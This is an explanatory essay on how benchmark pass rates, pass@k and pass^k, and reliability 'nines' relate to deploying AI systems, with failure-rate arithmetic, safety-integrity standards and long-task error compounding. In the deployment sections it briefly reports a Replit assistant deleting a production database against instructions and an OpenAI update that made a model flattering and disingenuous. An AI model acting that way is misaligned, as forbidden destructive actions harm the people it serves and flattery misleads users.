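# Judging AI systems by benchmark pass rates, and what 99 versus 99.99 percent reliability means for deployment

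## What a pass rate measures and what the nines mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. AI developers publish their systems' pass rates, the share of benchmark tasks each system got right, and people commonly use this number to summarize how good a system is. Researchers and forecasters take rising pass rates as a sign that AI is becoming more capable in general, and companies take a high pass rate as a sign that a system is ready for real work. Judging readiness this way is riskiest near the top of the scale, where 99 percent and 99.99 percent look almost alike on a chart, but a system at 99 percent fails one hundred times as often.

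### How HumanEval produces a number

To calculate a pass rate, evaluators run a system one or more times on each task, grade each run as a pass or a fail, and average the results. HumanEval, a coding benchmark from OpenAI, is a simple example. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a docstring, which describes what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. A program then runs the function on a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, that compare its output with the correct output. The run passes only if the function passes every test.

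Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code, had a 0.9 chance per run of passing a problem that asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. Its chance was 0.17 on a problem that asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. It was 0.005 on a problem that shows a function that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three, and asks for the function that unscrambles it.

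Chen and colleagues judged the code by running it because a function can be written correctly in many ways, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on similarity to a reference solution. They wrote the problems themselves because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises.

In 2021, the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, passed 28.8 percent of single attempts on HumanEval, and GPT-3 passed none. Four years later, the benchmark left little room for higher scores. When *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public table of results, stopped taking new models in July 2025, o4-mini had reached 99.3 percent in its high-effort setting. Each of the 164 problems is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so o4-mini failed about one problem per run. HumanEval rankings also no longer matched those on other benchmarks. OpenAI's o3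 had the best scores in the table on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), but it scored 87 to 88 percent on HumanEval, level with GPT-4o mini, a small model from the year before.

The newest scores come from a stricter version, HumanEval+. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) kept the 164 problems and added tests, which lowered single-attempt pass rates by up to 19.3 percent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran current models on HumanEval+ five times per problem. GPT-6 Astra came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93.3 percent of single attempts. The models' scores were close together, but scores on the same team's own benchmark of 507 customer-service and office tasks range from near zero to 66.5 percent. There, Astra ranked fifth among the models the team tested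 without further training.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses the usual term for this condition, calling a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer distinguish between models. Saturation is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a count in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation. Transcripts, the full records of how a model reached its answers, still contain some of the information missing from the scores. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, judge models that compared pairs of correct solutions to easy items predicted performance on harder items with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the scores. But the method failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

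### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

AI models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same task can end differently. Evaluators therefore report three quantities. pass@1, called the "pass rate" here, is the share of single attempts that the grader marks correct. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

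Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They argued that pass@k suits work such as coding, where tests can pick the good attempt out of a batch. But an airline passenger who wants to change a flight gets one attempt, and the next passenger with the same request should get the same result.

To estimate either quantity, an evaluator runs the task $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the successes $c$. The unbiased estimates for that task are

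$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. At $k=1$ both formulas reduce to $c/n$.

Suppose a system attempts one task five times, passes on runs 1, 2 and 3, and fails on runs 4 and 5. Its pass@1 is 3/5, or 0.6. Five runs contain ten different pairs. Only one pair, runs 4 and 5, contains no success, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. An evaluator could therefore report 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 for the same five runs, depending on the metric.

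Chen and colleagues show that skipping the counting and putting the measured pass@1 straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased estimate of pass@k. If the true chance of success is 0.6, the true pass@2 is 0.84. Over many repeats of the five-run experiment, the counting formula averages 0.84, but the shortcut averages only 0.79 because squaring $1-p$ keeps overestimates and underestimates of $p$ from cancelling.

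Another mistake is to count unit tests in the formula, where $n$ and $c$ must count separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes code that did this. In a made-up example, one agent passed 4 of 10 tests in a single submission and another passed 2 of 5. Both passed 40 percent of their tests and neither solved its task, yet the formula gave them "pass@5" scores of 0.976 and 1.0.

To interpret a high pass@k, readers also need to know how the answer is chosen from the k samples. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from an improved Codex, and at least one was right for 77.5 percent of problems, which is the success rate a user would get with a perfect checker. When they submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, they solved 44.5 percent.

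### When people do the grading

HumanEval can use a program as its grader because a function either returns the right output or does not. Many tasks have no such check, but a person can grade them instead. In the HumanEval paper, Chen and colleagues also had a model write the docstring for a given function. No test could grade the docstrings, so they read them and accepted those that specified the code accurately and uniquely. Because grading by hand is laborious, they used ten samples for each of the 164 problems, 1,640 in all, compared with 200 per problem for code. The model's pass@1 was 20.3 percent, which is a pass rate in the same sense as Codex's 28.8 percent for writing code.

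Some designers change the task so that a program can grade it. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote each customer request so that company policy allows only one correct final state of the database, and the grader compares the agent's final database state with it. This check is fast, but it can miss mistakes that a person would catch. For example, an agent can pass after processing the correct return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, even though the policy requires it.

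When a grader gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the pass rate depends partly on the threshold chosen for passing. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, sets the threshold at 0.75. Changing it to 0.70 or 0.80 had little effect on the ranking of models by pass^3 (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.93), while raising it to 0.90 changed the ranking more (0.74).

### Capability and reliability

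A single pass rate mixes capability, which is whether a system can do a task at all under good conditions, with reliability, which is whether it does the task every time, across repeats and small changes of input. For example, two systems could both score 50 percent, one by always passing the same half of the tasks and the other by passing every task half the time. The expected share of tasks passed at least once in two tries (pass@2) would be 50 percent for the first system and 75 percent for the second. The expected share passed both times (pass^2) would be 50 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second.

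Real systems fall in between. Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 percent of single attempts and passed 47.5 percent of the tasks on all 20 runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed only about 0.03 percent of them on all 20, so most of its successes must have come from tasks it passed every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, passed 51.7 percent of single attempts. It passed 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent on all 20 runs.

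The two properties can also change separately. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 17 scientific programming tasks, running each five times. When the model wrote the code in a single pass, its pass@3 was 90.6 percent and its pass^3 was 65.9 percent. When it worked inside OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, its pass@3 was about the same, at 91.2 percent, but its pass^3 rose to 78.8 percent. Seventeen tasks is a small sample, but these results are what we would expect if the framework helped the model repeat what it could already do.

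pass@k is an imperfect gauge of capability, because enough attempts will turn up rare successes. Codex's chance of 0.005 on the unscrambling problem implies about a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 runs, and whether that counts as being able to solve it is partly a matter of convention. Nor does pass@k set a limit on what more training could achieve, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

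Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, want "reliability" to cover more than repeated success. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they include whether a system can predict when it is likely to be wrong and how bad its failures are. They tested 14 models released over 18 months and found that accuracy had improved substantially but reliability only modestly. They call the findings tentative and their choice of measures partly subjective. A gap also appears when reliability means only consistent success. On the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models pass 96 to 98 percent of single attempts but average 85.8 percent when they must succeed across repeats and close variants.

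### The nines

Engineers count high levels of reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines, 99.9 percent is three and 99.99 percent is four. Each additional nine divides the failure rate, which is one minus the pass rate, by ten.

| Pass rate | Nines | Failure rate per task | Expected failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
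| 99.99% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Raising a pass rate from 99 to 99.99 percent adds 0.99 points and divides the failures by 100. The same gain from 50 percent would remove about 2 percent of the failures. On HumanEval, going from Codex's 28.8 percent to 99 percent would add about 70 points and divide the failures by about 71, a smaller factor than going from 99 to 99.99 percent.

A failure rate also needs a unit. One failure per 100 tasks is a different claim from one failure per 100 steps within a task or per 100 hours of operation, and a benchmark that grades whole tasks supports only the first.

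Rabanser and colleagues expect each nine to take about as much effort as the one before, so moving from 99 to 99.9 percent would be about as hard as moving from 90 to 99. This is their judgement, not a measurement. If they are right, a team could do years of hard, valuable work that shows up as a flat line on a chart of pass rates.

### Two questions about one number

One question about pass rates is whether a rising rate shows that AI systems are growing more capable in general. Answering it means comparing systems and considering tasks that the benchmark does not contain. Another question is whether a high rate justifies putting a system to work, which depends on how often that system will fail in a particular job and what happens when it does.

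A benchmark score can understate or overstate improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. HumanEval scores have almost no room left to rise, however much better models become at programming. Scores on other benchmarks may keep rising because the tasks have entered the models' training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew support from a benchmark of real software repairs because it was increasingly contaminated.

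The pass rate that a job needs depends heavily on who checks the output. The research version of Codex failed about 71 percent of single attempts at HumanEval. That same year, a separate production version, which may have done better, powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. A programmer who reads each suggestion can throw the bad ones away, so Rabanser and colleagues allow such tools a lower standard than systems that act alone. For unattended work with high stakes, they ask for three to five nines (99.9 to 99.999 percent). A system at 99 percent falls short of that, even if its score is the best on the benchmark and reflects real gains in ability.

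## How low a failure rate a deployment needs

A company can estimate what failure rate it could accept before looking at any benchmark. It has to know how many tasks the system will handle, how much harm an unnoticed failure would do, how likely someone is to notice a failure in time, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether a person approves each output before it takes effect. The answers vary so much that some jobs need less than 99 percent reliability and others need far more than 99.99 percent.

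### Working out a target

A hypothetical service that handles one million tasks a day would fail 10,000 of them at a 99 percent pass rate and 100 at 99.99 percent. If the company has enough staff to correct 500 failures a day, the system can fail at most 1 task in 2,000, so it needs a pass rate of at least 99.95 percent. An office that gives the same system 200 tasks a day would see about two failures a day at 99 percent, which one person could correct.

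The cost of a failure sets a separate limit. Let $q$ be the failure rate per task, $V$ the value of a success and $L$ the loss from a failure that nobody catches. If nobody catches any of them, the average value of a task is

$$(1-q)V - qL$$

and the system breaks even when $q = V/(V+L)$.

Suppose a success is worth 2 dollars and an undetected failure costs 500. At 99 percent reliability, the system loses about 3 dollars per task on average, because one failure costs more than 99 successes bring in. At 99.99 percent, it gains about 1.95 dollars per task. If a failure costs only 20 dollars, the system already gains about 1.78 dollars per task at 99 percent, and raising reliability to 99.99 percent adds about 22 cents.

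| Pass rate | Average value per task, failure costs 20 dollars | Average value per task, failure costs 500 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.78 | −3.02 |
| 99.9% | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| 99.99% | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Break-even failure rate | 1 in 11 | 1 in 251 |

Each additional nine is worth a tenth as much as the one before, because it removes a tenth as many failures. In the 500-dollar case, going from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth 4.52 dollars a task, and going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent another 45 cents. Volume does not change the break-even rate, but it changes how much a company should spend on improving on it. The 22 cents in the cheap case come to about 44 dollars a day for the office with 200 tasks and about 218,000 dollars a day for the service with a million.

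In practice, someone will catch some of the failures. If $d$ is the chance of catching a failure in time and $R$ is the cost of fixing it, the average loss per failure becomes $dR + (1-d)L$. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of the 500-dollar failures, and each one caught costs 5 dollars to redo. The average loss falls to 54.50 dollars, and the break-even failure rate rises to about 1 in 28. At 99 percent reliability, the system gains a little over 1.40 dollars per task before the company pays the checker. The checker has to read about 100 outputs to find one failure, so checking uses up the whole gain if each output takes more than about 1.40 dollars' worth of time.

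Companies may not know how many failures they catch. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article about running machine-learning models in service, cites a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners did not monitor their model's performance in production. One reason is that checking an answer as the model produces it can take about as much computing as producing it. Another is that fixed test questions can give false alarms. If the expected answer to "How many legs do humans have?" is "two", a better model that mentions amputees will trigger a warning.

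Repairs are also slower than with ordinary software, where engineers can usually release a fix quickly. Murphy and Underwood write that changing a model's instructions or redoing some of its fine-tuning can take days or weeks, including testing, and that a new model can take months and cost millions of dollars. A fault that adds 100 failures a day would cause 1,400 before a two-week repair took effect.

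An average failure rate is a poor guide when a single failure can do irreversible damage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A small firm that loses its only copy of its customer records may not survive to benefit from later tasks. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score and treat them as hard constraints. In their τ-bench runs, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, but even one, such as exposing a customer's data, can do serious harm. It makes sense to set a separate target for each kind of failure, with a loose one for a badly formatted reply and a very strict one for a deleted record.

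### When a person approves the output

Rabanser and colleagues accept a lower standard of reliability for tools whose output a person reviews. They think this review explains why coding assistants are widely used despite their errors. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable when working on its own.

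By the same arithmetic, having a person approve each suggestion can greatly lower the success rate a tool needs. If reading a suggestion takes 10 cents of a programmer's time and a good one saves 2 dollars, the tool breaks even when one suggestion in 20 is good. But this assumes that the programmer recognizes every bad suggestion. If the programmer misses one bad suggestion in 100 and each miss costs 500 dollars, the tool has to be right about 73 percent of the time to break even. Human reviewers do miss things, and a small change in how carefully they read can determine whether a tool with a mediocre pass rate is worth having.

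Checking is also a burden. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying answers.

A company could save some of this work by having a person check only the outputs that the system marks as doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether this is feasible by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that tasks they rated at 80 percent confidence succeeded closer to 80 percent of the time. But a well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones. If it succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and rates every task at 80 percent, it is perfectly calibrated. On τ-bench, confidence ratings had generally become better at separating successes from failures. On GAIA, a benchmark of general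 assistant tasks such as web research, they had not improved noticeably, and some of the newest models did worse. A company would need to test how well the ratings separate successes from failures on its own tasks before using high-confidence outputs unchecked.

### Targets in safety engineering

Engineers who build protective equipment calculate its allowable failure rate from the harm that people will tolerate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as a sensor and valve that shut off the flow into a tank when the pressure gets too high. In an example from Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a tank without protection would exceed its pressure limit once every five years. If the acceptable rate is once in 10,000 years, protection has to make this 2,000 times rarer, so a single shutdown function may fail at most once in every 2,000 times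 it has to act. Engineers could instead combine a function that fails once in 100 times with another device that fails once in 20, as long as they fail independently.

The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers use the failure rate per demand for functions that must act less than once a year on average, and the failure rate per hour for those that act more often or run continuously.

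| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Lundteigen's table gives these ranges, and *SIL Calculations* (2024), from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives the same ones per demand. Rabanser and colleagues give a stricter figure for SIL 4 than either table, a probability below 1 in 100,000. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate anything that reliable, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

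On these numbers alone, a function with a 99.99 percent success rate per demand would fall in SIL 3, but an AI system would need more than that pass rate to qualify. A SIL also sets requirements for design, software development and working procedures, partly because, as Lundteigen explains, the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure. Software faults, for example, can stay hidden until particular operating conditions trigger them. If an AI system misreads a certain kind of request every time, that failure is more like a hidden software fault than like a valve wearing out.

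Aviation has an even stricter limit, usually quoted as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, applies this limit to each catastrophic failure condition separately. A failure condition is a harmful state that faults in the aircraft's systems can cause, and an aircraft has many. Less severe conditions may occur more often, about once in 10 million flight hours for a "hazardous" one, which could kill a small number of people, and about once in 100,000 for a "major" one, which might injure people.

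The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from a rough calculation that British regulators began in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Such faults should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against this shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours. This makes the limit for the whole aircraft 100 times looser than the limit for each condition.

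The FAA does not treat these numbers as accident-rate goals, and meeting them is not enough for approval. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. If experience shows that a catastrophic condition can occur, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not conclusive. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports the whole method but is little evidence for the numbers alone.

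A company could use the same method for an AI system. Suppose that the service with a million tasks a day can tolerate one wrongly deleted customer account a year. That is one in 365 million tasks, a rate far too low for an ordinary benchmark to confirm. But if a separate program blocks wrongful deletions and misses only one in 10,000, the AI system can attempt a wrongful deletion once in every 36,500 tasks. This holds only if the program misses no more than one in 10,000 of the wrongful deletions that the AI system actually attempts.

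### Why the units matter

Comparing a failure rate per task with a rate per hour requires knowing how many tasks the system completes in an hour. At 99.99 percent per task, an agent that completes six tasks an hour fails about once every 1,700 hours, while the service with a million tasks a day fails about four times an hour. These hourly rates still don't show how close either system comes to the aviation target, because that target counts only catastrophic failures.

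The two columns of the SIL table agree only at about one demand a year. A function that fails once in 10,000 demands and gets one demand a year has a failure rate of about 1 in 88 million per hour, which is close to the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in both columns. If it acted every second, it would fail about every three hours.

Even within one field, people report failure rates in different units. The International Federation of Airworthiness points out that accident statistics may be per million flights, departures or flight hours. A long-haul airline makes fewer departures per hour in the air than a short-haul one, so which one looks safer can depend on the unit.

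### Is matching people good enough?

People often suggest that an AI system is ready when it makes no more mistakes than the people who do the job now. Applying this standard requires knowing how often those people fail. In a discussion of an online essay, *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a commenter estimates that human drivers crash about once in 100,000 miles and calls this around six nines of reliability. The estimate is a rough guess, and nobody in the discussion offers a measured rate. The number of nines also depends on the unit. At that crash rate, a driver has five nines per mile and four per ten-mile trip, and reaches six only when counted per hazard, with about ten hazards in each mile.

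To judge a system that enters invoices or answers refund requests, a company would have to measure how often its own staff make mistakes, since a driver's crash rate is of little use here. It could ask experienced employees to re-check a random sample of finished work, mixed with the AI system's work, without telling them which is which. If a second clerk normally checks each invoice, the fair comparison is between the two clerks together and whatever would replace them.

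Now suppose that the clerks and the AI system both make an error in 1 task in 100. The expected number of errors is the same, but the errors may be spread differently. If one of a thousand clerks misunderstands a refund rule, about one in a thousand of the customers the rule affects will get a wrong answer. If the AI system misunderstands it, all of them may get a wrong answer, and asking again may not help.

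In engineering, a common-cause failure is a fault that disables several supposedly separate parts, and it can undo most of the benefit of having several. The 61508 Association gives an example with three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. By the association's formulas and data, a single sensor fails about once in 450 demands, and the group would fail about once in 51,000 if the sensors failed independently. The association assumes that 10 percent of dangerous failures have a common cause, so the group fails about once in 4,200 demands. This makes the three sensors about 9 times as reliable as one, instead of over 100 times.

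Copies of one AI model have more in common than three sensors do. Their outputs are partly random, so some errors differ from user to user, but every copy has the same gaps in what it learned. Clerks can also share errors if they had the same training or read the same misleading manual. The share of an AI system's failures that repeat across users can't be calculated from the pass rate alone, so it has to be measured for each system.

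Murphy and Underwood describe a shared failure caused by a model update at OpenAI. The update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but the new version favored overly supportive, disingenuous replies. User feedback had contributed by rewarding behavior that people liked in the short term. The update affected many users at once, whereas a clerk who started flattering customers would have affected only their own customers.

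Whether this matters depends on how losses add up. Ten thousand small refund errors cost about the same whether they have one cause or ten thousand, so matching people's failure rate may well be enough. It may not be enough when failures do more damage by arriving together. An average of 500 failures a day could mean 500 every day, or a million on one day in 2,000 and none on the rest. The staff in the earlier example could keep up with 500 a day but not with a million at once.

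Shared failures also have an advantage. A mistake that recurs in thousands of conversations is easier to notice than thousands of unrelated ones, and one correction can fix it for everyone, while a company has to retrain clerks one by one. This helps only if someone is watching and can make the correction quickly. The survey that Murphy and Underwood cite suggests that many companies are not watching. I would not accept the human error rate as the target for a job where one mistake could harm many people before anyone notices.

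 The system should either fail less often than people do or serve few enough customers between checks that a shared mistake stays small.

### Does AI need more reliability than earlier technologies?

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that society should require more reliability from AI than any past technology has achieved. The argument is that people come to depend on useful technologies and then suffer when they fail, as Ireland did when blight destroyed its potatoes. AI could end up supporting medicine, electricity supply, government and defense at once, with AI systems relying on each other's outputs. On this view, even a perfect track record would not be enough, because the situations observed so far are a tiny part of those to come.

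One reply is that search engines are extremely unreliable and people have still made them useful. Coding assistants are a similar case. Both fit the arithmetic above, since a bad search result usually wastes only a few seconds and the reader decides whether to trust it. But the reply is weaker when another AI system reads the search results and acts on them, because there may be nobody to reject a bad one. The essay is also right that the harm from a failure can change. Once a company has dismissed the clerks who did a job, an outage that was once only a nuisance can stop its work entirely, and a failure-rate target based on the earlier harm will be too loose.

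The essay is less helpful on what to do about this. If no track record is good enough, there is no failure rate to aim for, and the same objection would apply to aircraft and power stations. Another commenter offers a more practical answer from nuclear engineering, and suggests assuming that containment will eventually fail and having a simple fallback that works when it does. Reactors have many backup cooling systems, but some also have a floor under the core shaped to separate molten fuel into masses too small to sustain a chain reaction if every other defense fails. For a system that can delete customer records, the equivalent would be a backup that the system has no permission to change or delete.

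## How small failure rates add up over long tasks

The failure-rate targets above apply to whole tasks, but AI agents do most tasks in steps. An agent that repairs a program may read a dozen files, run the tests, edit the code and run the tests again, and one bad edit can spoil the result. Each step therefore has to fail far less often than the target allows for the whole task.

### Multiplying the steps

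Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that the agent gets step $i$ right with probability $p_i$, and that any wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the separate chances. When every step has the same success rate $p$, this becomes

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n = p^n$$

At 99 percent per step, an agent completes 37 percent of its 100-step tasks. At 99.99 percent, it completes 99 percent of them. Setting $p^n$ equal to a success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

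$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 steps |

The company in the earlier example could tolerate one failure in 2,000 tasks. If each task takes 100 steps, the agent can fail on only about one step in 200,000.

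Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Going from 69 steps to 138 requires raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.5 percent, and the next doubling requires 99.75 percent. Each doubling requires halving the failure rate, so gains on a single-step benchmark shrink even as task length keeps doubling.

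The formula assumes equal rates, independent steps and no recovery from mistakes. Unequal rates within a task make little difference if the formula uses the correct average. If 99 steps succeed 99.99 percent of the time and one hard step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the agent completes the task 89.1 percent of the time. Putting the average rate into the formula gives 89.6 percent.

Success on long tasks depends heavily on whether steps fail independently. If an agent has a 99 percent success rate per step and its failures are independent, it completes 37 percent of its 100-step tasks. Another agent might misunderstand one task in 100 and get every step of it wrong, but make no mistakes on the other 99. Its success rate per step is also 99 percent, yet it completes 99 percent of its tasks. An evaluator therefore can't predict success on whole tasks from the success rate per step without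 also knowing how the failures cluster.

The formula also applies only when one mistake ruins the whole task. An agent that enters 100 invoices at 99 percent reliability will get about one wrong and leave the other 99 usable. METR, a research organization, makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where it publishes its measurements of AI agents. It counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or AI systems could split the work.

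### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Researchers can check the formula by giving agents the same kind of task at different lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs and compared three shapes of decline: a geometric curve (the $p^n$ formula), a straight line and a threshold. The geometric curve fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success dropped sharply at some length, and strong models were nearly perfect until they reached it. A company that tests such a model only on short tasks would miss the drop. The steepness of the decline depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the model.

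Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying it out badly. Each model got a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first.

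All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 99 percent per turn, that share would have stayed above half for 68 turns.

The researchers graded each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier wrong total did not by itself make later turns count as failures. The success rate per turn still fell as the runs went on. The researchers thought the growing length of the text might be confusing the model, or the model might be picking up on its own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy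 fell further as they inserted more errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches models to predict how a text will likely continue, and a text full of errors makes another error more likely. Larger models were no less prone to it, but recent "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, did not show it.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while R1, its reasoning version, could do more than 100. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By the formula, a system that completes 2,100 steps half the time fails about one step in 3,000. But for a model that answers without reasoning, a success rate measured on the first few steps can be far too high, so evaluators should measure later steps as well.

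### The half-life model

Most real tasks have no natural count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures length by the time a skilled person would need. In his model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next human-minute of work, however far it has come. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

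$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

which is the $p^n$ formula with very many very small steps. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so each agent has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time.

Let $T_p$ be the length of task that the agent completes with probability $p$. Solving $e^{-\lambda T_p} = p$ gives $T_p = -\ln p/\lambda$, and the half-life is $T_{50} = -\ln 0.5/\lambda$. Dividing one by the other removes the hazard:

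$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent therefore succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about one seventieth of the half-life. Beyond that, each additional nine of reliability divides the task length by about ten. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be at least 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds or less, and at least 99.99 percent reliable only on tasks of about half a second or less.

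Under the model, an agent that can do one day's work may also still fail to do two days' work in a row. If it has a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord used the model to estimate how long it would take agents to become highly reliable. METR had found that the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach 99 percent reliability at any given length about four years after they reached 50 percent, and each further nine would take about two more years. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a shorter doubling time of about 4.3 months. By Ord's formula, agents would then take a little over two years to go from 50 to 99 percent, and about 14 months for each further nine.

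### Testing the model on METR's data

METR's current test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR assigns each task a length by averaging the times of successful attempts by software engineers, who typically make about four timed attempts per task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For the 29 percent of tasks without valid timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

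AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Because METR estimates $\beta$ from the results, the ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon can differ from the 0.32 that the half-life model requires.

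Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, whereas Ord's model predicts they would be about three times shorter.

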